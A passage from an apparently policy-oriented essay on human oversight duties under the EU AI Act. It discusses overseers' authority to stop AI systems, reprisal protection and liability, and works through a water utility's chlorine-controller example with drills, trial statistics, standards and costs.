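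Workers in the EU already have a limited right to act in an emergency. Article 8(5) of the EU's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989) covers serious and imminent danger to a worker's own safety or that of other people. If workers cannot contact their immediate superior, the employer must ensure that they can take appropriate steps with the knowledge and equipment they have. They must not suffer any disadvantage for taking these steps unless they were careless or negligent.

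Article 8(5) would probably protect the night technician who stops an overdosing controller while the manager's phone is off, since "other persons" seems to include the townspeople. But it no longer applies if the manager answers and tells the technician to keep the controller running. It also does not apply to a recruiter who stops a biased hiring tool, because the tool threatens nobody's physical safety. The directive also forbids workers from disconnecting safety devices "arbitrarily". Switching off a faulty AI pressure monitor for good reason should not count as arbitrary, but an employer could remove the doubt by saying so in its procedures.

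| Rule | Who may act without asking | Protection from reprisal | What must justify the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore rule | Everyone on the installation | Yes | A reasonable expectation of serious harm |
| US nuclear rule | A senior operator, or someone more senior | Not in this rule; 10 CFR 50.7 protects employees who raise safety concerns | An emergency, and no equivalent lawful action immediately apparent |
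| EU worker safety directive | Any worker who cannot reach a superior | Yes, unless careless or negligent | Serious and imminent danger |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Overseers at digital labour platforms | Yes | No stated threshold |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Depends on what the deployer allows | None stated | No stated threshold |

### Whether people use the authority

People who are permitted to refuse an order often don't. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment in which an unknown "doctor" telephoned hospital nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on an unfamiliar drug's label. The hospital's rules forbade nurses to accept such orders by phone, but 21 of 22 were on their way to give the drug when an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and left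 them free to talk to colleagues. In that study, 2 of 18 were ready to comply. The samples were small and the studies differed in several ways, but the results suggest that people refuse more readily when they understand the danger and have someone to ask.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. Its owner, Transocean, already allowed any worker to stop a job, but in a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks before the explosion, only about half of those interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal, according to the *New York Times*. Fear was probably not the main cause of the disaster, because the crew had misread a pressure test and thought the well was sealed, and stop-work authority cannot help people who see no reason to use it. The US offshore safety regulator, BSEE, first required every offshore company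 to grant this authority in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013).

Lost production also deters people from stopping. David Weber and colleagues' 2018 *Safety Science* paper on stop-work decisions takes its title from the remark "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done".

A reprisal can happen without a manager's involvement. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch interviews with app-based drivers in about a dozen countries. Drivers were free to decline rides that seemed unsafe, but accepted them because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. An AI deployer could create the same pressure by accident. If a utility ranks its technicians by how many hours each one keeps the controller running, every stop hurts a technician's record, regardless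 of the written policy.

Some people act without any protection, but few deployers could count on having such a person on shift. During the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, an executive of the plant's owner, TEPCO, ordered the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into an overheating reactor. Yoshida quietly told his staff to ignore the order before announcing it over a video link, and the cooling continued. TEPCO later reprimanded him for not reporting this.

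### Authority in the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

Article 26(2) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires that overseers have the "necessary" authority and support, but it does not define authority, mention stopping the system or forbid reprisals.

The word "necessary" could still have some legal effect. In the earlier example, a technician who had to wait for a manager's approval could stop the dosing two minutes too late, and a regulator could reasonably find that the technician lacked the necessary authority. Protection from dismissal is harder to read into "support", which might mean only extra staff and a good manual. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act, but a technician who only presses a stop button has not reported a breach.

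The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) questions the assumption that human operators have the authority to decide. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) summarises the EDPS's advice, which includes letting operators act independently "without fear of repercussions". In a later checklist, described by DLA Piper, the EDPS asks organisations whether their operators have authority to override, suspend or disregard automated outputs. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that neither the AI Act nor EU data protection law does enough to integrate overseers into how organisations are run. None of this advice gives a dismissed overseer a claim in court.

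The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive is much more explicit. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through apps. Under Article 10(2), the people who oversee these companies' automated systems must have the authority to override automated decisions and must be protected from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for exercising their functions. "Other adverse treatment" would presumably include cutting an overseer's bonus for reinstating too many couriers. Unlike the 1989 directive, Article 10(2) does not require an imminent danger or make an exception for carelessness. However, a court might decide that an overseer who reinstated a friend's account was not exercising their functions and so was not protected.

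The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate an account. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, reported by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. If the platform's evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to prevent a recurrence, including discontinuing the system where appropriate. It must do this evaluation at least every two years, so a bias that develops slowly could persist for a long time between checks.

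The protection is weaker in court for overseers than for people who perform platform work. A courier who claims that a platform dismissed them for using their rights has to establish only facts that suggest this, and the platform must then prove it had another reason. This rule does not cover overseers, so one who loses their job in what the platform calls a restructuring, a month after overriding 200 suspensions, would have to prove the connection under ordinary national rules.

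Most AI overseers fall outside the directive. If a delivery app and a supermarket warehouse used the same software to allocate shifts, the AI Act would treat both uses as high-risk, but only the app's overseer would have the explicit protection. There is no obvious reason for the difference. The simplest fix would be to add the second half of the directive's Article 10(2) to Article 26(2) of the AI Act. Until then, a deployer can include the same protection in its employment contracts.

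Even on the platforms, the protection is mostly not yet in effect. All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by 1 December, and the fourth country appears to be Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The European Commission urged them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

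An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so an overseer at a German platform cannot yet enforce Article 10(2) against the employer. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, which may help a little. The EU's Court of Justice can also fine governments for delay. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for the late introduction of another law against reprisals, which protects whistleblowers.

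### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation and the organisation that built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Three Mile Island is one of her cases. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse, and early accounts focused on their mistake. But a control panel light had suggested that a relief valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The presidential commission on the accident found serious faults in the operators' training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

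Ordinary people seem inclined to blame the human operator more than the automated system. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made a mistake, participants blamed the driver more than the car. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors similarly charged the safety driver and not the company.

An oversight duty can create a moral crumple zone even if nobody intends it. Once a deployer has named an overseer, that person is the obvious one to blame for any accident, because the rota shows they were on duty and the logs record what they did. The engineer who set the alarm threshold and the director who cut the second night technician's post are harder to identify. The EU's 1989 workplace safety directive partly addresses this by providing that workers' safety duties do not affect the employer's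 responsibility. The AI Act likewise places the duty to suspend use of the system on the deployer, but this does not prevent the deployer from disciplining the overseer, or a prosecutor from charging the overseer under national criminal law.

### Who pays

The AI Act lets authorities fine a deployer but gives victims no general right to compensation. Someone who fell ill after a technician failed to stop the system would have to rely mainly on national liability law. In most European countries, employers are liable to victims for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. Countries differ on whether the employer can then recover the money from the technician. German courts generally rule this out for slight negligence, divide the loss for ordinary negligence and make the employee bear most of it only for gross negligence or intent.

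A victim usually has to prove that the deployer was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made this easier. If a deployer had failed to suspend a high-risk system when the AI Act required it, a court could in some cases have presumed that this failure caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

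Difficulty in proving a claim affects the operator's decision to stop the system as well as the victim's compensation. If the utility expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes, its own financial threshold for stopping the controller rises from 1.25 to 5 per cent.

Vietnam makes deployers of high-risk systems pay for harm even when they have followed the rules. A sick resident there would not need to find a careless technician, which removes one reason to look for a scapegoat. The rule is hard on a deployer that could not have detected the defect, especially if it cannot recover the money. In VGP's translation, the deployer may seek reimbursement from the provider or developer "subject to any agreement between the parties", which suggests that a contract can modify this right. In Viet Nam News' *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence*, the deployer may seek reimbursement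 only "if there is an agreement". Because the translations differ, a careful deployer would put the right in its contract.

The two translations also differ on an exemption from liability that could matter after a stop. In VGP's version, the deployer owes nothing for damage that occurs in "a state of emergency", which sounds like something a government declares. Viet Nam News has "emergency situations", which might cover an ambulance service that halts a dangerous dispatch system and causes delays. The second version is probably closer to the law's meaning, because Vietnam's civil code has a similar exemption for people who cause harm to avert a greater one.

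The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets victims claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court must presume a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a court could therefore have to presume that a chlorine controller is defective if it lacks the means of intervention that the article requires.

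The directive also limits a manufacturer's ability to avoid liability by blaming the overseer. If a defect and a technician's failure to press the stop button both contributed to an illness, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to claim a share from the utility under national law. However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so an applicant rejected by a biased tool would have to use discrimination law instead.

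It does little for a deployer after a false stop, because businesses cannot claim under it. The utility bears the cost of a night's manual dosing unless its contract requires the provider to pay for false alarms. It may also face claims from others, such as a factory that lost its water supply. If the utility had reason to consider the controller dangerous, it can argue that Article 26 required it to suspend use, but it would be safer if customers had agreed to this in advance. If an ambulance service stops its AI and callers wait longer, a court would probably ask whether the service had reason to stop and whether it had a reasonable fallback.

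### How far overseers should answer personally

There is a case for holding overseers responsible, because some failures are within their control, such as sleeping on shift, muting an alarm or approving 200 decisions without opening any of them. A fine on the company may never affect the person who did these things, but the threat of losing their job might. Victims can also reasonably expect an explanation from someone who was there. Pilots have both final authority and direct responsibility, and few passengers would want to change that. The offshore rule also gives workers both the "responsibility" and the authority to stop dangerous work.

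The case against punishing the overseer is strongest where they could not have done better. Punishing a technician for missing one fault among 26,000 normal doses will not make the next technician much more vigilant, and it may make them conceal near misses or refuse the job. Punishment also saves the organisation money, since replacing a technician costs less than fitting an independent sensor. Hindsight makes this worse, because an investigator who knows that the third reading mattered will find it hard to imagine that it looked like the other two that night.

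Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different conduct. An inquiry should begin with the deployer and ask whether the overseer had the information, the time and the permission to stop the system without fear. If not, the deployer is mainly responsible for the overseer's failure. If so, the inquiry should ask whether another trained person on the same shift, with the same screen and workload, would probably have acted differently. A technician who made an honest misjudgement that colleagues might also have made needs more training or a better alarm, but one who switched off the alarm to watch a film should answer for it, as should a supervisor who knew and did nothing.

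The same approach works for false stops. A technician who halts the controller on a reasonable suspicion should face no penalty, however much the stop cost, but this protection should not cover someone who regularly halts it to leave work early. The deployer can distinguish these cases more easily if it records what the technician knew at the time of the stop, before anyone learns whether there was a fault.

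## How a deployer would carry out the duty

Article 26 of the AI Act gives deployers duties but no procedure for carrying them out. Suppose the water utility buys a chlorine controller for its six plants in 2028, and the controller counts as high-risk. Eight technicians take turns in a control room at the largest plant. At night one technician is on duty, while a second and a manager are on call at home.

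### Before the purchase

The utility has most influence over the provider before it signs the contract, so it should ask its awkward questions then.

| Question for the provider | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Does the stop halt only the AI, or the pump as well? | The technician needs to know what is still running |
| Can staff stop the controller on site if the network fails? | A stop button on a screen may depend on the network |
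| How long did you assume a person would take to react? | One technician watching six plants may need longer |
| Can we feed the controller false readings without changing the real dose? | Realistic drills depend on this |
| Who holds the logs, and how quickly can we copy them? | The duty to keep logs covers only those the utility controls |
| Who answers your emergency line at 3 a.m.? | The utility may need help before the office opens |
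| Can we delay an update or return to the previous version? | An update can change how the controller fails |

The utility's contract should provide for a test mode and a night-time phone line. The Act does not expressly require either, so the utility may otherwise have no right to them.

If the utility wants a separate switch to disconnect the controller from the pump, it should ask the provider to include the switch in the instructions. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Adding a simple cut-off switch probably would not count as a substantial modification, but rewriting the controller's software to add one might.

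Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. In the assessment, they must describe how they will implement human oversight and what they will do if a risk materialises, and they must send the results to the market surveillance authority. A public hospital that buys an AI system to rank emergency patients would have to do this. The Act exempts critical infrastructure, so the water utility would not need an assessment, but it would still be wise to put its plans for oversight and for responding to risks in writing.

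### People and triggers

The utility then has to decide who may do what, and on what evidence. Its rules could fit on one page:

| What happens | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The dose reaches a fixed maximum | The pump refuses to go higher and the controller stops | Nobody, because the stop is automatic |
| The dose rises by a fifth within ten minutes while the flow stays the same | Stop the controller, then test the water by hand | The technician on duty |
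| The technician distrusts the controller for any other reason | Stop the controller, then test the water by hand | The technician on duty |
| A fault could also occur at other plants, or errors repeatedly exceed the provider's stated limits | Suspend the controller at all six plants | The manager on call |
| Someone has found the cause and tested the remedy | Restart | The head of operations |

Each role needs a deputy. For example, the technician could be allowed to suspend the controller everywhere if the manager does not answer within 15 minutes. The rules should also protect technicians from punishment for a stop made in good faith that proves unnecessary.

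### One night, minute by minute

At 2 a.m. a chlorine sensor at the largest plant begins to read too low. Over-chlorinated water takes 40 minutes to reach the first tap.

| Time since the first wrong dose | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | The dose has risen by a fifth, and an alarm sounds |
| 8 minutes | The technician stops the controller, and a simpler one sets the dose in proportion to the flow |
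| 14 minutes | A hand test shows that the new dose is normal but the water already in the outlet pipe has too much chlorine |
| 20 minutes | The technician diverts that water into a holding tank |
| 25 minutes | The technician phones the manager |
| 40 minutes | The manager suspends the controller at all six plants and calls in two more technicians |
| 1 hour | The technician copies the logs, and the manager phones the provider |
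| 2 hours | The manager sends a written notice to the provider and the market surveillance authority |
| 3 days | The provider explains why the controller trusted the faulty sensor |
| 12 days | The head of operations allows one plant to restart |

The technician acts before finding the cause, and the hand test checks that the stop has worked. The manager suspends the other five controllers because they use the same software and the same type of sensor. Nobody has yet shown that those five are faulty, but the utility now has reason to consider that they may be dangerous even when used according to the instructions.

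If the suspension means that each plant needs a hand test every two hours, and each test takes 40 minutes including the drive, six plants need four hours of work every two hours. That takes two people, so the manager calls in two more technicians.

### Whom to tell, and what to keep

No over-chlorinated water reached a tap, so this was probably not a serious incident. The utility must still inform the provider and the market surveillance authority of the risk without undue delay. If people had fallen seriously ill, it would have had to "immediately" inform the provider first and then the others. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

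The draft also treats a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours, and its reporting duties then pass to the deployer. Some infrastructure incidents have a two-day reporting deadline, so a utility that waited a full day for an answer might have only one day left. The utility should start writing the report after the first unanswered call. The draft lists contaminated water as a sign that a disruption is irreversible, so the two-day deadline could apply even if the supply is back to normal by morning.

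Water utilities may also have to report under other EU laws. The draft describes two of them, and national drinking-water rules can add a third:

| Whom to inform | When | In which cases |
|---|---|---|
| The health authority | At once | Unsafe water may have reached taps |
| The authority under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 hours, final report a month after that | A significant incident affecting networks or information systems |
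| The authority under the critical entities directive | Within 24 hours | An incident that significantly disrupts the water supply, or could |

The Commission has proposed limiting Article 73 reports in such sectors to violations of fundamental rights, but this would not clearly remove the separate duty under Article 26 to tell the AI authority about a dangerous system. The utility should keep all these phone numbers on one sheet and first call whoever can protect the public. The AI Act's order of notification covers only the provider, importer, distributor and market surveillance authorities, so the utility does not have to delay a call to the health authority.

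The utility should preserve the logs, software version, settings and sensor. It should also keep the technician's note of what the screen showed and why they stopped the controller, written before anyone knows the cause. The European Commission lists software updates, replaced hardware, changed settings and overwritten data among the changes that could spoil an investigation. A technician could unintentionally spoil one by recalibrating the faulty sensor. It is better to fit a new sensor and lock the old one away untouched. If the incident was serious, the utility should inform the authorities before making the replacement.

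### Deciding to restart

The head of operations should decide on the restart during the day, with advice from a technician who knows the controller. The night shift should not decide, because they may want a restart just so they can stop dosing by hand. The utility must also cooperate with any action the authorities take, according to the European Commission's page on Article 26.

Replaying the faulty sensor's readings is a much better test of the corrected controller than a week-long trial, because it shows directly whether the controller would make the same mistake again. Suppose the utility lets the controller calculate doses for seven days without controlling the pump. It will produce about 2,000 doses, but if it makes four serious errors a year, there is only a 7 per cent chance of one occurring that week. An uneventful week is therefore not enough to show that the utility no longer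 has reason to consider the controller dangerous.

When nobody finds the cause, the utility could add a second chlorine meter that stops the controller whenever the two readings disagree, and ask the provider to confirm in writing that this makes the controller safe to use. If the provider will not confirm it, the utility would find it hard to explain why it no longer has reason for concern.

In either case, it makes sense to restart one plant first, on a weekday morning with a technician beside the pump. The other five can follow a week later. The head of operations should record the reasons for restarting, because an inspector will ask for them if the fault returns.

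### Where the plan could fail

The technician succeeded that night partly because the fault occurred in the same building. If it had occurred at the most distant plant and the remote stop had failed, the technician would have arrived after 43 minutes (six until the alarm, two to decide and 35 to drive), which is three minutes too late. Distant plants therefore need an automatic limit on the pump. If a plant loses its connection to the control room, the technician will no longer receive its alarms, so the plant should switch to its simpler controller automatically.

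Stopping the system is also harder when the controller runs on the provider's servers. The utility cannot halt software on someone else's computer, and closing the window on its own screen leaves the software running. It needs a switch at the plant that blocks the software's commands to the pump. A hospital that uses a hosted system to rank emergency patients could cut the data connection, but the last ranking might stay on the ward's screens for hours. The hospital also has to remove or clearly mark the old scores so that nobody keeps using them.

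The provider may in turn depend on other companies. Article 25 requires the provider to have a written agreement with most suppliers of a high-risk system's components and services. The agreement must cover the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The utility can ask whether that help is available at night.

Systems that depend on one another are the hardest to stop. Suppose a second AI system schedules the utility's pumps and a third detects leaks from changes in chlorine levels. When the technician stops the controller, the leak detector may register the new dose as a burst pipe and fill the screen with alarms. The scheduler may also speed up the pumps to use cheap electricity while the backup controller is still settling. The utility needs a diagram of which systems use which data, and an order for stopping them. In this case, it could freeze the pump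 schedule first, then stop the controller and expect false leak alarms for an hour. It should rehearse the whole sequence, because testing each system separately would not reveal these effects.

### Checklists and tests

A utility that follows all this advice may still have to convince an inspector that its oversight works. In a 2025 position paper, Langer and colleagues compare two ways of testing compliance. With a checklist, an auditor asks, for example, whether there is a stop button or whether the overseer has had adequate training. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time, and the tester measures whether they detect faulty outputs and intervene correctly.

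Checklists take little effort, but the utility could have answered yes to both questions on the night its remote stop failed. Empirical tests provide real evidence, but specialists must design them, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example whether each update or change of staff requires a new test. The paper also warns that without concrete standards, a deployer could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

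Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That is probably too lenient for emergency stops, because a checklist is most misleading when every answer is yes. A deployer should always test the emergency stop and use the checklist only for matters such as contracts and staff rotas.

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that having a person in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act in the time available. Crick proposes controllability, authority and contestability as tests, and wants claims of meaningful oversight to be backed by evidence.

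### Drills and planted faults

In a drill, staff rehearse the whole response, including the call to the provider's emergency line and the switch to the backup. A planted fault tests only whether a technician who does not expect a problem notices one and stops the controller. The utility needs both and should run some of each at night. Staff can also practise with the draft reporting form from the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, which would show them early whether their logs lack facts that the authorities want.

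The utility should record how long each stop takes, from the first visible sign until the dose is back within its limits, and pay most attention to the slowest times. It should also count missed stops, which planted faults reveal, and false stops, which show up only in ordinary shifts. With a threshold as low as the utility's, a year without false stops may mean that technicians are waiting too long.

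A few successful trials prove very little. If technicians really caught only 90 per cent of faults, they would still have a 35 per cent chance of catching ten in a row. To claim a detection rate of at least *r* with 95 per cent confidence, and with no misses, the utility needs *n* trials, where:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*r*)

For a rate of 90 per cent, that gives 29 trials. A single miss raises the number considerably:

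| Claimed detection rate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

At one planted fault a week, 59 trials would take almost 14 months. If the provider updates the controller every three months, the utility can complete only 13 trials on each version. Even if all 13 succeed, it cannot claim a success rate above 79 per cent. The utility could run more trials just after each update, or use a simulator. Machines are much easier to test. At one minute per trial, the utility could test the stop switch 299 times in about five hours.

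The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real faults. With 59 trials, each of the eight technicians gets about seven, so the overall result could be good even if one of them missed most faults. Repeating the same sensor fault 59 times would not test whether technicians would catch a stuck valve.

Korea's guidelines for high-impact AI offer a useful routine. As Eichen describes them, developers and businesses that use AI should set an inspection cycle, name the people responsible, and keep compliance records for five years. The EU requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short to show whether technicians are getting slower from year to year.

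### Technical standards

Standards could eventually spare each deployer from inventing its own tests, but most of those on human oversight are unfinished.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Published in April 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging | Final draft in June 2026 |
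| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft of August 2026; comments closed on 7 October |

The European drafts come from JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. An earlier version of prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229*). The committee has since split the material, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) now covers only logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) notes that this draft and its international counterpart were both still unfinished in June.

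The German standards body DIN has published a separate part on human oversight for comment in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The contents list covers several problems that Article 14 leaves open, including how much time a person has to react, what to do when nobody can intervene in real time, and how to test for automation bias. It also distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. The chlorine controller would need alerts, while a hiring tool would depend mainly on later review. Another clause covers limits to residual risk (the danger that remains after other safeguards) where a provider relies on measures that the deployer carries out. This may be the most valuable clause for the utility, since a provider might otherwise leave a serious hazard for the night technician to manage. DIN accepted comments for two months, and the committee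 may still change the text.

Even a finished European standard would help the utility only indirectly. If the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements it covers. That would help show that the controller satisfies Article 14, but not that the utility has competent people on shift. ISO/IEC 42105 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is intended for all types of organisation, so it may be more useful to a deployer, but it is guidance and would not create the same presumption. ISO still listed it as under development in June, so for now the utility can use TS 8200 (ISO/IEC, 2024), which covers the transfer of control from a machine to a person, the resources this takes and how to verify it.

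### What organisations do now

Surveys suggest that many organisations do not yet check their AI systems thoroughly. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that 65 per cent of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 per cent had tested for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these tests. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 27 per cent of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that staff reviewed all the AI's output before use. Neither survey measured whether anyone could stop a system in time, and both predate the EU's duties.

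Reports from workplaces are less systematic. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that companies often give oversight to someone they already employ, or bring back former senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors may know the work well, but they lack the authority that Article 26 requires unless the company grants it. McClune also cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading, which an employer might never have noticed if it only counted completed reviews.

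### Whether small deployers can afford it

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost a deployer about €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on the use. At €40 an hour, that pays for 125 to 200 hours a year, or roughly three hours a week. This would cover the utility's planted faults, since 59 trials would cost about €2,400 if each took two people half an hour.

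The estimate would not cover the cost of having someone watch a screen day and night. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,600, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five and a half people. At €60,000 each, that is about €330,000 a year. A waterworks with three employees could not afford this and might reasonably object that the law favours large competitors. Langer and colleagues add that unclear standards are a particular problem for small businesses, which have no compliance department to interpret them.

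The Act does not require constant watching in every case. Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a small employer might oversee a hiring tool properly with a few hours of review a month. For a chlorine controller, an independent meter with an automatic cut-off and a technician on call could protect the public better than a tired person watching a screen. If this arrangement cost €10,000 a year, it would cover its cost by preventing one accident with €1.6 million of avoidable harm every 160 years, while the permanent post would have to prevent one about every five years.

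Small waterworks could also share a control room, as long as each gives the shared staff written authority to stop its controller. Waterworks that still cannot afford a working fallback would keep their customers safer by staying with their existing simple timers, because they could not safely suspend an AI controller without a fallback.
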